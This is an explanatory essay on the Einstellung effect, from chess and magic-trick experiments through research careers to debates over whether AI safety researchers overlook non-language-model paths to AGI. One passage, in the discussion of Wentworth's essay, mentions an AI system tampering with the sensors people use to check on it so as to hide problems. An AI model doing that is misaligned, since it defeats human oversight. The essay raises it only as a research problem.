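Bilalić and colleagues also found that experts who had first worked on the two-solution problem took an average of 78 seconds to solve the one-solution version, in which the familiar mate was no longer possible. A group of similar skill who saw only the one-solution version took 37 seconds. The researchers conclude that the familiar idea continues to distract people even when it no longer works.

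As with the earlier solving times, players may have spent some of the extra 41 seconds noticing that the smothered mate no longer worked. The slower group also did not include players who had found the short mate on their first attempt.

These times also bear on the objection that players miss the short mate simply because they stop looking too soon. In the earlier experiment, masters and candidate masters gave up after about eight seconds. The players whose eye movements the researchers recorded seem to have looked for longer. Scientific American says that they took an average of 37 seconds before insisting that the smothered mate was the fastest. (This is the same number as the solving time above, but it describes something else, and one of the two may be a mix-up.)

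Suppose the players spent ten of those 37 seconds finding the smothered mate, leaving 27 to search for the short one. If nothing obstructed them, and they needed 37 seconds on average to find the short mate, each had a 52% chance (1 − exp(−27/37)) of finding it in time. All five would then miss it only about 3% of the time. Early stopping is therefore a less convincing explanation here than in the earlier experiment. The estimate is rough, partly because the players who needed 37 seconds may have included some stronger than candidate masters.

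### When the familiar move is a blunder

In these chess studies the familiar mate either worked or was impossible, but Heather Sheridan and Eyal Reingold varied how good the familiar move was. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (2013), they gave 17 experts and 17 club players four test positions, mixed with eight others to hide the study's purpose. Players had up to three minutes to choose White's best move. Each test position resembled a well-known checkmate in one corner of the board, but Black's defenders made the mate impossible, and the best move was elsewhere on the board.

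In one position, the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight of the 17 players in each group chose it. In the other three positions, it was a blunder that lost material or badly weakened White's position. None of the experts chose it, and most of the club players avoided it too.

The eye movements followed the same pattern. When the familiar move was good, the experts and non-experts who chose it kept looking at that corner throughout. The nine experts who found one of the best moves gradually looked elsewhere. When the familiar move was a blunder, both groups gradually looked away from it.

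The samples are too small for the equal numbers to show that skill offers no protection. Eight out of 17 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 72%. The nine experts who avoided the familiar move all found a very good one, and across the four positions the experts chose better moves than the club players did.

Sheridan and Reingold suggest that when the familiar move is a blunder, seeing that it loses gives players a reason to look for another. Players get no such feedback when the familiar move is good, so the effect may be worst when people have no sign that their method falls short.

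Nobody told the players which moves were blunders, though. They had to work it out by considering Black's replies, so this sort of feedback depends on skill. In interviews afterwards, two of the eight experts and four of the eight club players who had chosen the good move had not ruled out checkmate. These six hadn't noticed that the familiar idea had failed. Others correctly thought the move improved White's position, and several experts weren't sure it was the best one.

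The experiment is a fairly weak test of the feedback explanation. Only one position had a good-but-not-best familiar move, so the result could be due to something else about that position, such as how hard its best move was to find. Every player also saw this position before the three blunder positions, and meeting one tempting checkmate that didn't work may have made them more careful. And a player who avoids a blunder by rejecting the familiar move can still settle for a mediocre move instead of finding the best one.

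The earlier chess experiments are better evidence that failure helps. When moving a single piece made the familiar solution fail, players did much better, and this improvement is harder to attribute to some other difference between the positions.

Looking time is also ambiguous. Some of the experts who found a best move still looked at the tempting corner, apparently because they were planning how the move would help their pieces there. One of them wanted to bring an idle knight into the attack. Across the four positions, experts spent 62% of their time looking at the corner and club players 63%, but the experts made an average of 27 visits of 2.4 seconds, while the club players made 18 visits of 3.4 seconds. Sheridan and Reingold therefore recommend counting visits as well as measuring time. Planning is less of a problem for interpreting the 2008 study, because nobody in the two-solution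 group found the short mate, so nobody could have been planning how to use it.

### Dropping the idea but keeping its assumptions

The people in Blech and colleagues' experiment could see that the old method gave the wrong amount of water each time, but they still tried variations of it. So failure may stop people from giving the familiar answer without stopping them from thinking along the same lines.

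In *It is magic! How impossible solutions prevent the discovery of obvious ones?*, Thomas, Didierjean and Kuhn had a magician perform a card trick for 120 students, one at a time. The magician placed the queen of clubs on top of the deck and then appeared to produce the same card from a back pocket. The trick worked because the pocket already held a second queen of clubs. Each student saw one of three versions, with 40 students per version, and had unlimited time to explain the trick.

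| What the magician did before producing the card | Students who thought of a duplicate card |
|---|---|
| pretended to hide a card in one hand | 12.5% |
| pretended to hide a card, then showed that the hand was empty | 60% |
| showed that the hand was empty, without pretending | 87.5% |

Seeing the empty hand closed about 63% of the gap between students who saw only the pretence and those who never saw it. Many students who saw it empty still missed the simple answer, even though only one of the 40 in the middle row still said that the magician had hidden the card in the hand. The rest knew that this was impossible. Thomas and colleagues propose that some had given up this idea but kept its assumption that there was only one queen of clubs, so they looked for another way to move that card and couldn't find one.

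An earlier study by Thomas and Didierjean had the opposite result. A magician correctly predicted which of six face-down cards a person would choose, because all six were the same. People who first heard a false explanation, that the magician could influence their choice with gestures, were less likely to discover the secret. But once the experimenters ruled out that explanation, most found the true one. The researchers suspect that an unlikely idea from someone else is easier to abandon than an obvious one that people worked out themselves. That's plausible, but the two studies also used different tricks, so the idea needs a direct test.

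Whether people find a better method may also depend on the kind of method it is. The chess players who recovered needed only another way for the queen to attack the king, which was already part of how they thought about the game. The students had to give up an assumption they may not have known they were making. If this is the important difference, seeing a method fail will be enough for people to find a better one that rests on the same assumptions, but often won't be enough if they have to question those assumptions. For example, an AI safety researcher might correctly abandon a test that has stopped working and then design a new one that relies on the same mistaken idea of how the system learns.

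### Does the same mechanism explain other biases?

Bilalić and colleagues propose that the process they found in chess underlies many other errors. Their examples include confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and doctors' habit of forming an early opinion and missing signs that contradict it. They also cite a memory effect, in which people given the names of some American states later recall fewer states than people given none. In a perceptual example, people shown a black three of hearts often report a red one, even after looking for a full second.

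The 2010 review presents this as a proposal for other researchers to test. Scientific American goes further and calls the Einstellung effect "the basis for many cognitive biases". It says jurors' early verdicts and interviewers' preference for attractive candidates are also "driven by" the effect.

In each of these errors, an idea that is already active affects how people deal with what comes next, but the errors happen at different stages. The chess players hardly looked at the squares they needed. The political experts whom the review cites as a parallel must have noticed the evidence against their theories, because they discounted it and kept the theories. In the memory effect, there is nothing to look at. If "attention" covers all of these, the claim becomes very hard to disprove.

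The players also had different motives from Paul Broca, the nineteenth-century French neurologist who is Scientific American's main historical example. They wanted to find a shorter mate and had no reason to protect the long one. Broca measured brains, and he corrected for body size when French brains turned out smaller than German ones, but not when women's brains turned out smaller than men's. According to the article, he could not accept the conclusion that the French were less intelligent.

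The best-studied case is radiology, where readers who find one abnormality in an image become more likely to miss another. In *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) review three explanations. People may stop searching once they have found something, they may start looking for more of the same, or the first discovery may use up attention and memory they need to find the second. Each explanation has some support, but none accounts for all the results.

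The explanation closest to the chess loop is that people who have found one target look for more like it. In simulated baggage screening, people missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first, as the loop would suggest. But they still missed some that were identical to the first, which a bias towards similar targets can't explain. In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, so most of these errors had little to do with looking in the wrong place. Adamo and colleagues also describe experiments in which people missed fewer second targets if the first disappeared from the screen once they had found it. This could be because the first target no longer took up memory, though the chess loop might predict the same result.

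Newer evidence gives more support to the idea that people miss things because they stop searching early. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, asked 60 people without medical training, and then a smaller group of radiologists, to find faint faces hidden in pictures of forests. Some pictures had a face that was easy to find, some had a hard one, and some had both. Both groups missed the hard face more often when there was also an easy one. This effect was largest in those who stopped searching soonest after finding the easy face.

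The task deliberately imposed time pressure, with an average target of 30 seconds per picture, so early stopping may matter less when people can take as long as they like. Even so, Hollingworth and colleagues found early stopping in working radiologists, and it is a different problem from the one in the chess recordings. More time might help someone who stops too early, but a player who keeps going back to the same squares could spend the extra time on them too.

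## Whether the effect extends from single problems to research careers

In most of the experiments described so far, one person worked on one problem for a few minutes. The prediction about AI safety researchers concerns a community over many years, and no experiment has tested anything on that scale. A field can also neglect a better method for reasons other than a familiar one coming to mind first.

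In 1714, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) recounts that Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser, insisted that the answer would come from astronomy. John Harrison, a Yorkshire carpenter, solved the problem with a clock. Newton had considered a clock and judged it unpromising, rather than overlooking it because he was used to another method. He had told Parliament that a clock would work in theory, but that nobody had yet made one that could cope with a ship's motion and changes of temperature.

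A research community can go years without using a better method because nobody thinks of it, because people think of it but undervalue it, or because they value it but lack the means to switch. Only the first of these can be an Einstellung effect, but all three look the same from outside.

### What would have to hold

The laboratory results support a prediction about careers only if a familiar solution can keep people from seeing alternatives for years. The chess results are better evidence for this than the jar results, because the players had learned the smothered mate long before the experiment. But they found the other mate once a single piece had moved. A researcher may work on one problem for months, interrupted by holidays, failed experiments and critical reviews, any of which could prompt a fresh start.

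The effect would also require a better method that these researchers could have found. Luchins knew that the short method was easy because people without the practice used it. Research has no such control group, so if a field goes ten years without finding a better method, perhaps nobody of any background could have found it in that time.

A strong Einstellung effect in individual researchers predicts little about whether their whole field will miss a better method, unless they tend to have the same blind spot. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each of 50 researchers has a 90% chance of missing the method. If they miss it independently, the chance that all 50 do is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Now suppose that half the time, because of their shared training, all of them miss the method, and the other half of the time each independently has an 80% chance of missing it. Each researcher still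 has a 90% chance of missing it overall, but the chance that all 50 do is now about 50%.

Shared textbooks, software and supervisors could produce an Einstellung effect across a group of researchers, while a mixture of people could prevent it. Pelletier and Wirtz (2023) measured the variety in biomedical scientists' past papers. Scientists with more varied records helped teams combine distant ideas, but only when more specialised colleagues balanced them. A team may therefore be more flexible than most of its members.

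The last condition is that one person's discovery fails to spread. Once someone publishes a better method, other researchers no longer have to think of it themselves. If they still don't use it, they probably haven't heard of it, don't believe in it or lack the resources to change.

### Staying put with open eyes

Incentives could keep researchers on familiar topics even if they saw every alternative. FQxI's *Risky Business*, a 2026 article about why scientists play safe, describes a study of 41 million papers by James Evans and colleagues. Authors who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, and their careers advanced faster. But the AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas, perhaps because those fields have more data. A young scientist may choose a crowded field for its tools and jobs while knowing exactly what is being neglected.

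Funding could also narrow a field's direction without changing how its members think. *The field factor* hypothesizes that when companies publish more of a field's research, they steer it in particular directions and encourage secrecy. The field's papers might then combine a wider range of ideas but fewer that are very far apart.

Selection could also produce this effect. In a hypothetical field of 100 people, half prefer the standard method and half would rather try others. If a tenth of the second group leaves each year because the jobs go to the first, and nobody joins the field, about 17 of the second group remain after ten years. Supporters of the standard method then make up 74% of the field, up from 50%, though nobody has changed their mind. Similar selection may operate among alignment researchers. The resistance to new ideas that people have long complained of in senior scientists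 could also partly reflect who stayed and was promoted.

### What it costs to move

The largest study of scientists who change direction is *The pivot penalty in research*, which Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues published in Nature in 2025. It covers millions of papers and patents. The researchers measured how far a scientist had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the same person's earlier work. Scores run from 0, for the same mix of journals, to 1, for no overlap. Someone who used to cite journals X and Y equally and now cites Y and Z equally would score 0.5.

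Impact fell steeply as papers moved further from their authors' earlier work. About 7% of the papers that stayed closest to that work were in the most cited 5% for their field and year, compared with about 2% of those that moved furthest. The decline appeared in nearly every field, had grown over five decades, and also affected scientists who turned to COVID-19 research when the pandemic began.

These scientists had all found something else to work on, so the study can't show that people fail to see alternatives. It does show that papers far from a scientist's earlier work were less likely to be highly cited. At those rates, a scientist who writes 20 papers could expect 1.4 highly cited ones by staying in the same area and 0.4 by moving far from it. That difference might be enough to keep someone who cares about citations where they are, even after they notice a more important problem elsewhere.

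Citations are an imperfect measure of what a move achieves, because work on a neglected problem has few readers to cite it. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of the study under an earlier title, also found that the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer suggested other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned measuring distance by journals rather than fields.

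*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes were less likely to get in if they were changing discipline, although they had not yet built up the expertise and reputation that an established scientist loses by moving. The penalty therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from years of practice at something else. A recommendation from somebody who published in the new discipline appeared to remove about three quarters of it. A letter doesn't change how an applicant thinks, so much of the penalty seems to come from how committees judge unfamiliar candidates.

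The committees' doubts may have been partly justified. Applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. They may have lacked training in the new field, a disadvantage of switching that has little to do with a familiar idea blocking a better one.

### Does fast change favour specialists?

When a field changes quickly, its specialists have the most knowledge that can become outdated, but are also best prepared to understand what is new. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) tested which matters more by studying mathematicians after the collapse of the Soviet Union.

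Soviet mathematicians had worked largely in isolation because the government restricted their travel and kept them from publishing abroad. They were further ahead in some subfields than in others, so when their results reached the rest of the world after 1989, subfields such as integral equations and Fourier analysis suddenly had much more new material than others. Mathematicians elsewhere had not caused this change, so it came close to a natural experiment.

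The researchers followed 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians from 1980 to 2000. They measured the breadth of each person's work before the collapse as

1 − √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*₃₃²),

where each *s* is the share of the person's papers in one of 33 subfields of pure mathematics. Specialists had published in only one subfield, which gives a score of 0. Generalists were the top 10%, with scores above 0.290. Someone who divides their papers equally between two subfields scores 0.293, so a "generalist" here could be a pure mathematician with two specialities.

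The table gives the change in specialists' output after 1989 relative to generalists' output. The figures for the most affected subfields combine two of the paper's estimates.

| Specialists compared with generalists | Less affected subfields | Most affected subfields |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | −8% | about +26% |
| Papers weighted by citations | −22% | about +43% |

Specialists gained in the subfields where the most new results arrived and lost ground elsewhere. They also became more sought after as collaborators in the most affected subfields, so part of their success may have come from that demand rather than from using the new results better. Competition for jobs from Soviet emigrants probably doesn't explain the pattern, because it also appeared among mathematicians in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians.

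The paper cites Luchins's jars as evidence that specialising has a mental drawback, but its data are publications, citations and co-authors. These show who benefited from new knowledge, which concerns the drawbacks and rewards of acting on it, but not what anyone failed to notice. One mathematician's story even suggests that the obstacle was access to knowledge in another country, not a failure to search widely. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck for 20 years on a problem about how ordered sets become disordered, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet mathematician then told him that colleagues in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

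Other evidence suggests the opposite. Nagle and Teodoridis (2020), in *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, studied what happened when researchers unexpectedly began to use Microsoft's Kinect, a cheap motion sensor made for video games. Among researchers of similar ability who had never worked on motion sensing, those with more varied backgrounds were better at recognising and using the new technology. Recognising it is similar to seeing an alternative, but these researchers may also have found it easier to use because they were more likely to know somebody who could help.

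The two studies may disagree because they involved different kinds of change. The Soviet results arrived in the specialists' own subfields, where they already understood most of what they needed, while the Kinect came from outside the fields of everyone in the comparison. The bridge experiment, in which the change hurt experts more than novices, involved a third kind, because the new rule made part of the experts' knowledge false. Teodoridis and colleagues make a similar distinction, warning that specialists may have no advantage in a scientific revolution, when a discovery overturns the foundations of a field.

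The mathematics result fits poorly with Dane's theory. If entrenchment depends on the environment in which people learned, specialists from subfields that had been changing slowly should have coped badly when the change sped up. But the new results mostly added to what they knew and gave them little reason to abandon it, so stable schemas may have been an advantage.

Working in a fast-moving field therefore doesn't prepare specialists for every kind of change. A researcher who has spent ten years learning about new language models could become very quick to understand the next one and still be poorly prepared for a system that learns in a different way.

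### Reviewers with the idea in front of them

Some research never happens because other scientists decline to fund it. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) redesigned an American medical school's grant competition on endocrine (hormone system) disease, with the school's agreement. The competition drew 150 proposals, and 142 medical researchers each scored 15 of them, assigned at random, from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's identities.

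The researchers measured how close a proposal was to a reviewer's own work by comparing the standard keywords that librarians use to index medical papers. Reviewers whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was most distant. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the gap can't be due to experts receiving worse proposals.

The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its keywords that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical research. A typical proposal had 12 keywords, and so 66 pairs. Some novelty helped, but the most novel fifth of proposals did badly. Overall, going from the least to the most novel was associated with a 2.7-point fall in score. This part of the analysis used only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because the researchers had the necessary background information only for applicants from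 the host university.

Because the reviewers had read the new idea, the study may show a failure to value it rather than a failure to think of it. Boudreau and colleagues believe that reviewers misjudge novel proposals because they interpret them through existing knowledge. This resembles a person being misled by a schema. But nobody knew the proposals' true quality, and the researchers concede that the novel ones may simply have been worse on average.

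If deep knowledge of a field made people hostile to departures from it, the closest experts should have penalised novelty the most. The researchers found no significant sign of this, which counts against entrenchment as the cause, although with 689 scores the study could have missed a moderate difference. Experts were harsher about everything near their own work, apparently because they could see more of its flaws.

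Boudreau and colleagues also discuss evidence that seems to contradict theirs. A study of committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, found that proposals citing a committee member's work were more likely to win funding. Those committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals together, so friendship or reputation could have outweighed the flaws the experts noticed.

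Whatever the cause, low scores have lasting effects. According to figures that Boudreau and colleagues cite, scientists abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the line of research behind them. If nobody is working on an idea, a later observer might wrongly conclude that nobody has thought of it.

### Outsiders who solve posted problems

Jeppesen and Lakhani came closer to testing whether specialists overlook solutions. They studied InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems and offer prizes averaging about $30,000. The companies' own scientists had already tried to solve most of the problems, some of them for years. Of the 166 problems, 49 were solved. Jeppesen and Lakhani also mention an earlier case in which a physicist solved a chemical engineering problem by applying electromagnetism.

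The researchers surveyed people who had submitted solutions and received 320 complete answers, 39 from winners. Respondents rated the problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it). Each step away from their own field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. Taken literally, this means somebody at 7 had about 21% better odds than somebody at 1, but estimates from this kind of model are usually in percentage points, which would make the effect much larger. Either way, the evidence is thin, because the result was on the edge of statistical significance and weakened further when the researchers left out people who had worked in teams.

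Women also won more often. Jeppesen and Lakhani took this as a second sign that outsiders have an advantage, because women have often been excluded from the scientific establishment. Their model suggests a large difference, but among everyone who submitted, including those who ignored the survey, 9 of 113 women (8%) and 50 of 880 men (6%) won. A gap of that size could easily be chance, though this comparison doesn't adjust for who chose to enter.

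The outsiders' success does not show that an Einstellung effect kept the companies' scientists from seeing the solutions, because companies post the problems they have failed to solve. If their scientists solve 95 problems out of 100 and post the other five, outsiders can succeed only on problems that insiders failed to solve. The number of attempts also matters. On average, ten people submitted solutions to each problem, and about 5% of submissions won. Even if each outsider were no better than a company scientist, ten independent attempts at that rate would solve about 40% of the problems, more than the 30% that were solved.

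The winners' methods are more informative. Nearly three quarters said they had based their answer at least partly on an existing solution, their own or somebody else's. Winners also spent an average of 112 hours, compared with 33 for the others, and people with fewer scientific interests did slightly better. The winners seem to have had habits of thought too. Many were apparently specialists whose familiar solution happened to fit somebody else's problem, as chess players' knowledge of coloured squares happened to fit the domino puzzle.

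Of the four main studies, this one comes closest to showing people failing to see a solution. Some company scientists probably missed a solution because they kept thinking along the usual lines. But others may never have learned the method that worked, in which case their usual thinking couldn't have distracted them from it.

### Biologists who nearly found RNA interference

For *Near Misses in the Breakthrough Discovery Process* (2017), Sen Chai interviewed biologists who came close to discovering RNA interference, to find out what they had overlooked. In this process, double-stranded RNA, a relative of DNA, silences a matching gene. Andrew Fire and Craig Mello reported it in worms in 1998 and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Plant scientists had seen something similar in 1990, when petunias given an extra gene for purple pigment produced white flowers.

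Chai identifies three reasons for the near misses and attributes them all to rigid adherence to a paradigm. Some scientists did not notice or recognise results that should have surprised them. Others actively resisted the solution, so they must have known of it but did not value it. Still others failed to connect what separate research communities knew. A worm biologist who had never heard of the petunia results lacked a fact that a newcomer would also have lacked.

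This is the best evidence here that failures to see happen in real research, and it shows how they mix with other causes in a single discovery. In an earlier draft, *Moving Beyond Bibliometrics* (2013), Chai argued that existing theories predict breakthroughs poorly because they are based on rare successes instead of the many failures. But scientists interviewed about their failures now know the answer, so an odd result that seemed like a contaminated sample at the time can look like an obvious clue 15 years later.

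The interviews also can't show that experience was to blame. That would require a comparison with less experienced biologists who saw the same odd results and were equally able to interpret them. If the less experienced group recognised the anomaly more often, the case for an Einstellung effect in research would be much stronger.

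## The arguments about AI safety researchers

Some people who work on AI safety think their field is overlooking what matters most. They disagree about why, and many of their colleagues reject the criticism. Most of the dispute has taken place in essays and their comment sections, so the evidence is much thinner than it is for chess players.

### Byrnes and the 95%

"Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) estimates that probably more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. Byrnes instead expects superintelligence to come from "brain-like AGI", which would learn in roughly the way the human brain does. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of mental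 tasks people can. Byrnes thinks a small group could build brain-like AGI with very little computing power.

Byrnes also claims that many of the 95% readily agree, if asked, that AI methods might change before superintelligence arrives, but answer every other question about the future as if the methods will stay the same. For example, when discussing how an AI could learn to run a restaurant, they suggest training it on emails and files from successful restaurant owners, or building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. No human owner learned the job that way, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like system wouldn't need to either. One commenter agreed that this was a real difference but expected it to have little effect on how fast AI advances.

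The 95% figure is an impression, not a count. Byrnes supports it by listing employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and by describing a visit to the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Twenty posts in a row were about today's language models or assumed that such models would scale up to superintelligence. Even if only 86% of all posts fit that description, a run of twenty would occur about 5% of the time. A post's topic also shows what its author works on, which may differ from what the author expects to happen.

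In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), many people in the field expected the first human-level AI to be a larger language model with some additions, while a few thought it would take bigger breakthroughs. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, only 27% of the whole sample agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI. On a five-point scale, safety researchers averaged 3.57, compared with 2.40 and 2.29 in the other two groups.

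Safety researchers therefore seem to have more faith in current methods than other AI experts do, though an average of 3.57 suggests mild agreement rather than the near-consensus Byrnes describes. The group may also have included only seven people, since all five averages the survey gives for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh (3.57 is 25/7). Working on language models may not explain the difference between the groups, because people who think current methods will soon produce AGI have more reason to go into safety research in the first place.

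### How far the comparison with chess players goes

The chess players who missed the short mate said they were looking for one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares of the familiar mate. Byrnes describes a similar mismatch between what researchers say about their thinking and how they think.

One reader's comment on Byrnes's post is the nearest thing to a first-hand report of this. The reader wrote that the argument was only one step away from things they already knew, but people had been talking so much about AI descended from language models that the reader "just stopped thinking about" any other kind. Another commenter was surprised that anybody found the idea new, since others had been making similar arguments for years. The first reader's lapse sounds like a familiar idea crowding out another, but it ended as soon as they read the post, so it was not very deeply rooted.

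The mismatch can also have an innocent explanation. A different commenter estimated a chance of about 65% that language models will be the main route to AGI, if AGI arrives before 2035. If someone with this view answers ten questions about the future of AI based on the most likely case, all ten answers will assume language models, even though the person sees a 35% chance that this assumption is wrong. The answers will sound the same as those of someone who has never considered an alternative. To tell the two people apart, an interviewer would have to ask what they would do if language models were not the main route.

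This commenter had clearly thought about those cases. They gave only about a 30% chance that superintelligence would come mainly from scaling up language models, and they said most of their own work assumes little about the kind of AI involved, except that it can be trained and that its progress is fairly slow.

A more basic difference from chess is that nobody knows whether brain-like AGI is possible in the near future. The chess experimenters knew that a shorter mate existed, and players who had missed it found it once the familiar one was blocked. Several people who read Byrnes's whole argument still disagreed with it. They knew the idea by then, so they were disputing the strength of the evidence for it. An Einstellung effect might explain why researchers rarely raise the subject themselves, but it does not explain well why they were not persuaded.

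### Wentworth's explanation: who stays in the field

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth compares most safety researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He attributes this mainly to selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers.

Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. After a few months she understands why the problem is so hard, realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He gets some small results and feels that he is making progress, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. Anyone can see these results, but it is hard to measure whether his work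 makes a catastrophe less likely.

Funding only people who get results can change a field quickly. Suppose that 50 newcomers choose hard problems and 50 choose easy ones, that 10% of the first group and 80% of the second have results at the end of each grant, and that only people with results get another. After two grants, an average of 32 people remain on the easy problems and 0.5 on the hard ones. This is not an Einstellung effect, because all 50 people who chose hard problems saw them. Wentworth thinks something similar happens inside companies. The head of an AI company who wants to move fast will tend to adopt the ideas of whichever safety expert seems to allow it.

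Wentworth's second explanation is psychological, and he calls it "flinching away". A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide the problems they are looking for. She briefly wonders whether there is a solution that doesn't depend on accurate sensors. She sees nowhere to start, so within seconds she goes back to easier problems, and later she finds reasons to justify doing so.

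This is closer to the jar experiments, but the cause is almost the reverse. People who use the long method on a two-solution problem stop looking because they have an answer, whereas Carol stops because she has none. She is also new to the field, so long experience can't be what is holding her back. Wentworth thinks progress takes more training, roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, because such people tend to see a way into problems where others see none. That fits the view that greater expertise makes people more flexible. It would also fit Kuhn's view, since the physicists would be new to the field.

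Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and links to other essays for the argument. One later reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct decision to work on problems where progress is possible, and also thought the post was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Another found the account of flinching insightful, but argued that people can do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem. Wentworth concedes that under the selection model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The model explains how a field could go wrong without noticing, but it can't establish that AI safety research has done so.

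### Gauthier and the horses of New York

In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Gauthier raised a different worry, that a safety solution may be so closely tied to current techniques that it becomes useless when they change. This worry doesn't depend on researchers overlooking anything.

Gauthier uses the example of horses. New York had more than a hundred thousand working horses in the 1890s, and their manure was a serious threat to public health. People responded sensibly, with street sweepers and special sites for dumping the waste. When cars replaced the horses, the manure problem disappeared, but cars brought new dangers, such as exhaust fumes, that experts on manure had no way to prepare for. Some dangers carried over, since both horses and cars run into people, but airbags and traffic lights were not based on methods for controlling a runaway horse.

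Gauthier listed features of machine learning that might not last. For example, developers usually train a system before releasing it, the system learns through many small adjustments, and it has a defined task. A safety method that relies on several of these features fails if any one of them disappears. Suppose that each feature has a 90% chance of lasting until the most dangerous systems arrive, independently of the others. A method that relies on one feature then has a 90% chance of still being useful, one that relies on four has a 66% chance, and one that relies on eight has a 43% chance. In practice, a single new technique might remove several features at once, so the chance would fall less steeply as the number of features grows.

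Several reviewers of Gauthier's draft thought that safety research might survive such a change. Gauthier agreed about the most philosophical work but doubted that more technical work would survive. Others suggested that safety research could produce the new techniques, because making a system reliable may require a better way of building it. Safety researchers would then be among the first to understand those techniques.

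### The case for expecting more of the same

Google DeepMind's safety researchers state the assumption openly. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list "current paradigm continuation" as the first of five assumptions behind their plans. They argue that current methods have a strong record and face no obvious barrier to further progress before about 2030. They also argue that any rival approach would start with far less money and far fewer trained people, and would struggle to attract investment while current methods keep improving. They know of no rival that comes close. But they accept that they could be wrong, in which case many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate".

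At least one large group has stated the assumption, set out what would refute it and defended it. None of the chess players did this for the smothered mate. But the group's arguments about money and staff are weaker than they look, because they could explain why a better approach would get little funding as easily as why no better approach exists.

Even if the current paradigm continues, safety methods designed for language models could stop working. Shah and colleagues define the paradigm very broadly, as scaling up computing power and data, using learning and search to exploit them, and improving the algorithms. Their two examples of something outside it are systems that hardly learn at all and computer copies of human brains. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would learn and search, so it might count as part of the current paradigm by this definition.

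In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that even a new paradigm would probably have a lot in common with language models. He treats AI methods as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning in 2010 to the transformer, the design behind language models, in 2017. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning.

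Alexander estimates how soon the next big change will come with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that expects things to last about as long again as they already have. If the last change of a given size was *T* years ago, the chance of another within the next *t* years is

*t* / (*T* + *t*).

Alexander uses the ages of past advances to argue against people who think the need for a new paradigm makes AGI a distant concern. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally big advance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, which is 16 years old, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

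The same formula gives a safety researcher with 20 years of work ahead a 69% chance of seeing an advance as big as the transformer and a 56% chance of seeing one as big as deep learning. The formula is crude and ignores everything specific to AI, but researchers who accept it should expect to need new methods at some point, even if AI progress looks smooth overall.

Others expect future systems to be extended large language models (LLMs). A commenter on Byrnes's post, who has built models of part of the brain, thinks that AGI will look like "extra stuff stapled to an LLM". *my research agenda and work* (2026), by a researcher who spent 23 years in a laboratory that modelled the brain, gives a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI capable of taking over will be an advanced language model with human abilities that current models lack, mainly lasting memory, awareness of its own mistakes and better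 control of long plans. The researcher also sees more people than three years ago thinking in detail about how language models will change, though still too few. This is one person's impression, like Byrnes's 95%, but it suggests that the habit Byrnes complains about is weakening.

The mental habits of human researchers would matter less if AI systems did most of the work. Shah and colleagues think AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking in AI safety. Language models might also help find the next paradigm, but in 2025 Byrnes expected them to remain ordinary research tools, like a software library or a search engine. Byrnes added that the greater problem would be the world after the paradigm changed, whoever discovered the new one.

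Researchers who favour experiments also argue that hands-on experience carries over, mostly as skill at designing tests and noticing when a result is wrong. Early theoretical work on AI safety often assumed idealised agents, such as ones with unlimited computing power, and real neural networks didn't fit those assumptions well. These researchers think the field began to make reliable progress once people could test their ideas on working systems. Shah and colleagues likewise plan to test their approach on each new generation of models to expose mistaken assumptions.

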